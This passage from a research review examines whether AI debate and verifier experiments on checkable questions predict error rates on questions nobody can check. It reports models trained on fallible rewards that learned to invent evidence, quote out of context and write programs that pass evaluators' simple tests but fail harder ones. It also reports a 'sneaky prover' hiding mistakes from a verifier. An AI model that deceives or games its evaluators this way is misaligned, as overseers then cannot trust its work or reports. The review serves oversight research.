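| Stories, reward based on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

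After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Evaluators missed the flaws in the programs because they tested simple inputs. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. The programs also became less readable, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs (558 seconds versus 540) but made more mistakes.

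One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Three tests picked at random from that set would have had about a 98% chance of including one it failed. An opponent who tried more varied inputs would probably have found a failure quickly and could have shown it to the evaluator.

The same is true of most of the deception in the story answers. The model invented evidence, quoted lines out of context and argued more consistently for wrong answers than it had before training. Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. An opponent with the passage could have searched it for an invented quotation or supplied the missing context. Some arguments contained subtler errors about cause and effect, which take more work to explain, but nothing suggests that these were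 impossible for a careful reader to find.

It is also unclear whether the models knew that their answers were wrong, as the definition of an obfuscated argument requires. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had trained to plant bugs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. They conclude that unintended deception may differ from the deliberate kind. Alternatively, the model may not have known its program was wrong, so there was no internal sign of deception to detect.

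When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The problem therefore came largely from using a reward that wrong answers could earn. Training on the verdicts of a fallible debate judge has the same weakness, although an opponent can point out some of the errors.

### A model rewarded for being wrong

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to mislead. The model solved grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a verifier when it played a "helpful" prover, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier was a smaller model that scored one solution at a time, without an opponent's critique.

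In each round of training, the researchers used the answer key to train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. In the first few rounds, the verifier eventually scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but this took more training each round.

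A larger verifier was much harder to fool. The researchers also trained separate sneaky provers to attack verifiers of different sizes. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of these attacks succeeded after the initial round, even with 8,000 training steps. Size explains part of the smaller verifier's vulnerability, which suggests it missed flaws that a better verifier could recognize.

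One wrong solution from late in training concerns Tom and Jerry, who have 1,150 square feet to paint and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution sets up the problem correctly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The verifier gave the solution a high score, even though anyone could find the error with a calculator.

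Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the wrong solutions. Over successive rounds, the average rating rose, while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low. The sneaky prover was confining its mistakes to a smaller part of an otherwise sound solution. GPT-4 could still find that part, so these flaws, too, were missed even though they could be found.

The human evidence is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They recognized a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, though the share fell in later rounds. The researchers call this study potentially flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or become tired.

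An obfuscated argument hides a mistake among correct steps and is too large to check. A grade-school solution can hide a mistake this way, but it is small enough to check. The prover was also instructed to introduce a subtle flaw, so it may have known where the flaw was, unlike a debater with an obfuscated argument.

### Models that could choose to be right

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried a milder way to make a model mislead. They instructed the proposer to give wrong final answers to the mathematics problems but still rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first, it made unexplained leaps and sometimes said that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems as well as a proposer with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it was easier to win by solving a problem correctly than by defending a wrong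 answer.

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover didn't have that option, because it was rewarded for convincing solutions only if they were wrong. The contrast suggests that a proposer free to choose its answer will have little incentive to obfuscate on problems it can solve. Experiments with open roles may therefore contain few obfuscated arguments, even if a debater assigned the wrong answer could construct one. The incentive could be stronger when the model can't find a right answer but can find a persuasive wrong one, although obfuscation in the strict sense also requires the model to know that its answer is wrong.

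Even when Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it used simple tricks, such as inventing arithmetic errors, that a more careful judge could have caught. In Michael and colleagues' story debates, the most common errors were that the honest debater left out evidence and that the judge overlooked arguments, which are not obfuscation either.

These observations don't show that obfuscation is rare, even on checkable questions. None of these experiments specifically rewarded a debater for building arguments whose flaws an equally capable opponent couldn't find. A dishonest debater who can win by inventing a quotation doesn't need to build an argument out of many claims that can't be settled. Obfuscation might become more common once judges and opponents learn to catch the simpler tricks.

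### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how often obfuscated arguments win on checkable questions and on matched questions that nobody can check. Recent experiments use only checkable questions. Elasky and colleagues say their results on code and logic puzzles need further validation before they count as evidence about less clear-cut subjects. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether debate's benefits extend to tasks without verifiable answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical remedy for obfuscation and call for empirical research, but their guarantees don't indicate how often the problem arises.

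Experimenters can't directly compare obfuscation on questions with and without answer keys, because without a key they can't tell which debates the honest side lost, let alone sort those losses by cause. They could instead use two sets of questions with hidden answer keys. The honest debater would have a short refutation of the false answer in only one set. The sets should otherwise be similar in subject, debate length and how often the debaters know the answer on their own. The experimenters would reward the dishonest debater for obfuscating and apply the four questions to every loss.

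If obfuscation decided 2% of debates in one set and 6% in the other, such a study would need about 370 debates per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Michael and colleagues had only about two dozen wrongly decided debates to examine. Someone would also have to search each lost argument for its flaw with far more effort than the debater could put in, which is easy for a short program but a lot of work for a physics argument with hundreds of steps.

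## How far the estimate carries over to questions without known answers

Without such a study, nobody knows how much more often debate goes wrong on target questions than on checkable ones. But a short calculation shows how large the difference could be and what an experimenter would need to know to estimate it.

### How obfuscation changes the error rate

Let q be the share of debates that contain an obfuscated argument, a the error rate in debates without one, and b the error rate in debates with one. The overall error rate is then:

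e = (1 − q)a + qb

Suppose a is 5% and b is 45%. A value of b near 50% is plausible because, according to Buhl and colleagues, a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw, which leaves the judge little better off than flipping a coin. The value of b could be above 50% if the judge takes the honest debater's failure to name a flaw as a sign that there isn't one.

| | Test questions | Target questions |
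|---|---|---|
| Debates with an obfuscated argument (q) | 2% | 30% |
| Wrong verdicts in debates without one, as a share of all debates | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Wrong verdicts in debates with one, as a share of all debates | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Error rate (e) | 5.8% | 17% |

The experimenter would report 5.8%, about a third of the true rate on target questions. If a and b are the same for both sets, writing the formula once for each set and subtracting gives the gap:

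e_target − e_test = (q_target − q_test)(b − a)

In the example, that is 28% of 40 percentage points, or 11.2 points. The gap is zero if obfuscated arguments are equally common in both sets, or if judges handle them as well as other arguments, so that b equals a.

The values of a and b may also differ between the two sets. The full difference is:

e_target − e_test = (q_target − q_test)(b_test − a_test) + (1 − q_target)(a_target − a_test) + q_target(b_target − b_test)

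The second term is positive if judges make more ordinary mistakes on target questions, and the third is positive if obfuscated arguments are more convincing on those questions. If a rises to 10% and b to 60%, these terms add 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points, and the true error rate is 25%. Either term could also be negative.

A gap of this size could undermine a safety argument. Buhl and colleagues propose comparing the number of bad actions a system is likely to take with the number it would need to sabotage a research project. Suppose a system takes 100 actions before its developers reset it, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. An error rate of 5.8% would mean about six bad actions on average, which seems tolerable, but a rate of 17% would mean 17, which is more than sabotage requires.

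### Why a larger test set doesn't help

Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not the gap between the measured error rate and the rate on target questions. With 1,000 debates and a measured error of 5.8%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.4% to 7.2%. With 100,000 debates, it narrows to about 5.7% to 5.9%. The true rate on target questions is still 17%, so the larger experiment makes the experimenter more confident in a figure that doesn't apply to those questions.

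Machine learning researchers call this problem distribution shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which no amount of labeled data from one population can replace a sample from the population of interest. Supervisors have a sample of the questions they want answered, but not the right answers. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which such unlabeled data is not enough either, because the two populations differ only in their labels.

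*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to inputs. Without further assumptions about the classifier or how the populations differ, estimating its accuracy on unlabeled data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data. A debate judge is a classifier because it labels answers as right or wrong. So without such assumptions, a supervisor would have to know how to answer the target questions before they could tell how often the judge gets them wrong.

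The error rate on target questions depends on what we assume carries over from the test set. Suppose a fifth of the proposed answers in the test set are wrong, and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It then accepts 78% of all answers, and 7.7% of those are wrong. On target questions, the judge accepts only 60% of answers. If it is still equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, half of the proposed answers and 25% of the accepted ones are wrong. But if an accepted answer is as likely to be right as before, only 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. Nothing the supervisor can see shows which assumption is right. Garg and colleagues compare a similar pair of assumptions and show that a method that works under one gives the wrong error rate under the other.

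A test set with no obfuscated arguments also can't be used to estimate b, because q_test is zero and the measured error equals a. If a is 5% and 30% of target debates contain obfuscated arguments, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, depending on b.

Including a few obfuscated arguments in the test set helps only slightly. If 2% of 1,000 debates contain them, the experimenter has 20 debates from which to estimate b. If nine of those 20 verdicts were wrong, the estimate would be 45%, with an interval of roughly 23% to 67%, which would put the error rate on target questions between 10% and 24%. The experimenter would also have to identify all 20 debates, including those the honest debater won.

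### What researchers expect

Arcadia Alignment began with automatically checkable tasks because it believes that if debate training brings no improvement there, it "almost certainly won't" on tasks that are harder to judge. But success on checkable tasks would not show that debate works on harder-to-judge ones. The group worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate. It plans to test debate on such questions next.

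The inference is sound if a, b and q are all at least as high on the tasks that are harder to judge. That is likely for q, given how researchers choose checkable questions. But a protocol that needs stable arguments may fail on mathematical proofs and still work for conclusions that rest on many studies. Results can also differ between checkable tasks, as they did for Arcadia Alignment's rebuttals, so failure on several kinds of task would be much stronger evidence against debate than failure on one.

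Buhl and colleagues' safety argument requires a proof instead of a measured debate error. The proof must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process, impractical to run, in which simulated human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The developer must then show that this process usually reaches the truth, which depends partly on how reliable human judgment is. They suggest using known answers for the narrower purpose of checking that reliability, by comparing them with people's judgments in fields such as mathematics.

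Buhl and colleagues list several defeaters, their term for reasons the evidence might not support the claim. One is that the comparison may not generalize to fields where nobody can verify the answers. In those fields, a developer could at least check whether people's judgments seem reasonable or show known biases, but people may have biases nobody has identified. Random mistakes should average out during training, so the developer needs to limit only systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low that limit should be.

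This approach avoids estimating q_target from test questions, because the proof is supposed to cover obfuscation. But the proof applies only to stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that the arguments on target questions will be stable. They also want experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments emerge as the theory predicts.

Kenton and colleagues tested their 2026 training method only on mathematics, and warn that it may behave differently on open-ended research, summaries of long documents and questions involving value judgments. Without an objective answer to refer to, they think an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. That would raise *a*, even if nobody used obfuscated arguments. But a judge who assesses only the argument, not the final answer, would have an easier task, which could lower *a*.

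In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic, although three of the four also wrote the safety case sketch. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of research implies about the safety of the next AI model. They point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on such a task, nobody can directly measure whether good performance on easier tasks carries over to it. The ways forward they see are a theory that reliably predicts when performance carries over, or better methods for evaluating the hard tasks. Debate might be such a method, but using it to test whether debate works on those tasks would be circular.

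Bowkis and colleagues also describe an error that can occur even if every individual claim is right. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion about an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about an unsafe model is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols can't combine such uncertain evidence properly. Questions about stories, exam topics and short programs rarely require combining uncertain evidence, so error rates measured on them mostly miss this error.

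### Reweighting the test questions

An experimenter can adjust the estimate by calculating separate error rates for questions with and without a short refutation, then weighting each rate by that type's share of the target questions. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test questions have a short refutation, and judges get 5% of them wrong. They get 30% of the other 50 wrong, so the overall error rate is 6.25%. If 40% of target questions have no short refutation, the adjusted rate is:

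0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

Garg and colleagues give two conditions under which reweighting works. Every type of target question must also occur in the test set, and within each type, the relationship between what the judge sees and the right answer must be the same in both sets.

Existing test sets probably come close to failing the first condition, because few of their questions lack a short refutation. In the example, 50 questions have to represent 40% of all target questions, so the interval around the adjusted rate is wide, about 10% to 20%. Adding questions to the test set would narrow the interval, but only if they also lack a short refutation.

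The second condition is harder to check. A mathematics problem and a decision about research strategy may both lack a short refutation, but judges may get one wrong more often than the other.

The experimenter also has to estimate how many target questions lack a short refutation. A debater could search for one on each of a sample of target questions. If it finds none, there may be no short refutation, or the debater may have missed it. The share of questions where it finds none is therefore an upper limit on the share that lack one, assuming the refutations it does find are genuine.

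Garg and colleagues' own method uses a classifier's confidence instead. Applied to debate, the method would set a confidence threshold such that the share of test verdicts below the threshold equals the measured error rate. The predicted error rate is then the share of target verdicts below that threshold. In their experiments, mostly on images, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But they acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of shift. An increase in obfuscated arguments could be one such shift, if those arguments mislead judges without lowering their confidence.

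### Planting an answer or an error

An experimenter can use the question about secret prime factors to make sure that a test set contains obfuscated arguments, which makes it possible to measure b. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test closer to actual research, in which one team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The first team would know where the errors are, so the experimenters could record which kinds escape detection. They could also run debates about the same papers and score the verdicts.

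The result carries over only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. Planted errors may be easier to find because someone had to think of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. The prime-factor question may instead be too hard, since few natural errors are likely to be as difficult to find as the factors of a 600-digit number. It may also be possible to find some planted errors with more effort, and a wrong verdict on those would not be evidence about obfuscation.

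Planting errors can't reveal how common obfuscated arguments are among target questions, because the experimenter decides how many to plant. But once a and b are known, a developer can work out how common they could be before debate becomes too unreliable. If a project can tolerate an error rate of 10%, and a and b are 5% and 45%, the limit is:

q_target ≤ (10% − 5%) / (45% − 5%) = 12.5%

The developer would then have to argue that at most one in eight target debates contains an obfuscated argument. If b is 60%, the limit falls to about one in eleven.

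### Waiting for an answer

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have answers later. An experimenter could hold debates on them now and score the verdicts as the answers become known.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a collection of unsolved questions that would be suitable, although they used it to test individual models. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had enough views and votes, then used AI models and human reviewers to select 500. The models screened for questions that were clear, difficult, solvable in principle and objective enough for someone to verify the answer.

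Nie and colleagues also designed procedures in which AI models check proposed answers without an answer key. They measured the accuracy of these checks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, with known answers. They then tried the same models and instructions on 30 answered questions, selected by the same criteria as the unsolved ones, and report that the performance carried over. This directly tests whether accuracy on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another, but not whether it predicts accuracy on questions nobody has answered. The sample is also small, so even a checker that made no mistakes on the 30 questions could have a true error rate of about 9.5%.

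Waiting for answers introduces a bias, because some questions are easier to settle than others. Suppose an experimenter holds debates on 500 open questions, of which 30% involve an obfuscated argument. After a few years, researchers have answered 15% of the ordinary questions but only 5% of those with an obfuscated argument. Only one in eight of the roughly 60 answered questions then involves an obfuscated argument. If debate goes wrong on 5% of ordinary questions (a) and 45% of those with an obfuscated argument (b), the measured error rate would be 10%, compared with a true rate of 17%.

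Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker version that uses research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so that the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. Models with earlier cutoffs would allow more questions but would be weaker debaters. This version has a similar bias, since questions that completed projects clearly answered may differ from those that nobody could settle.

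An experimenter could avoid the bias by choosing target questions at random and spending whatever it takes to answer all of them. If judges were wrong on 17 out of 100 such questions, the interval for their error rate would be about 10% to 24%. That would be better evidence about the target questions than 100,000 debates on stories or school mathematics. But some target questions may be impossible to answer in time on any budget, and leaving them out would bring the bias back.

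### Withholding a reliable checker

Experimenters can also use checkable questions to study how the error rate changes as models improve. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* for systems that save money by having a cheap model answer questions. A second model, the verifier, reviews each answer, and a stronger model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. The researchers used mathematics problems and withheld the reference answers from the verifier, as debate experimenters do with their judges, but their setup had no critic.

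With the same verifier, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were harder to spot. On more difficult problems, replacing the verifier with a stronger one cut false acceptances from 42% to between 5% and 9%. However, one of the stronger verifiers rejected 46% of the answers, though only 39% were wrong.

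Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the cheap model by training it on corrections of its rejected answers, but this made it worse. The true error rate of the answers the system delivered varied between 14% and 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed at about 3%. They ran this training only once, so the exact figures may not be typical, but the gap is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

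If debate judges behave like these verifiers, an error rate measured with today's debaters could be too low for stronger debaters facing the same judge. An experimenter could repeat the measurement with successively stronger debaters and extrapolate. The extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and is similar on the target questions. Adding a critic may change the trend.

Rajput and colleagues did not test tasks without clear answers. For those, they suggest building a checker from an expensive group of AI models, validating it on mathematics, and trusting it where there is no answer key. But the checker's accuracy on mathematics might not carry over either. It would be least reliable on obfuscated arguments. If no model in the group could find the flaw, the checker might accept the false answer and count the judge's wrong verdict as correct.
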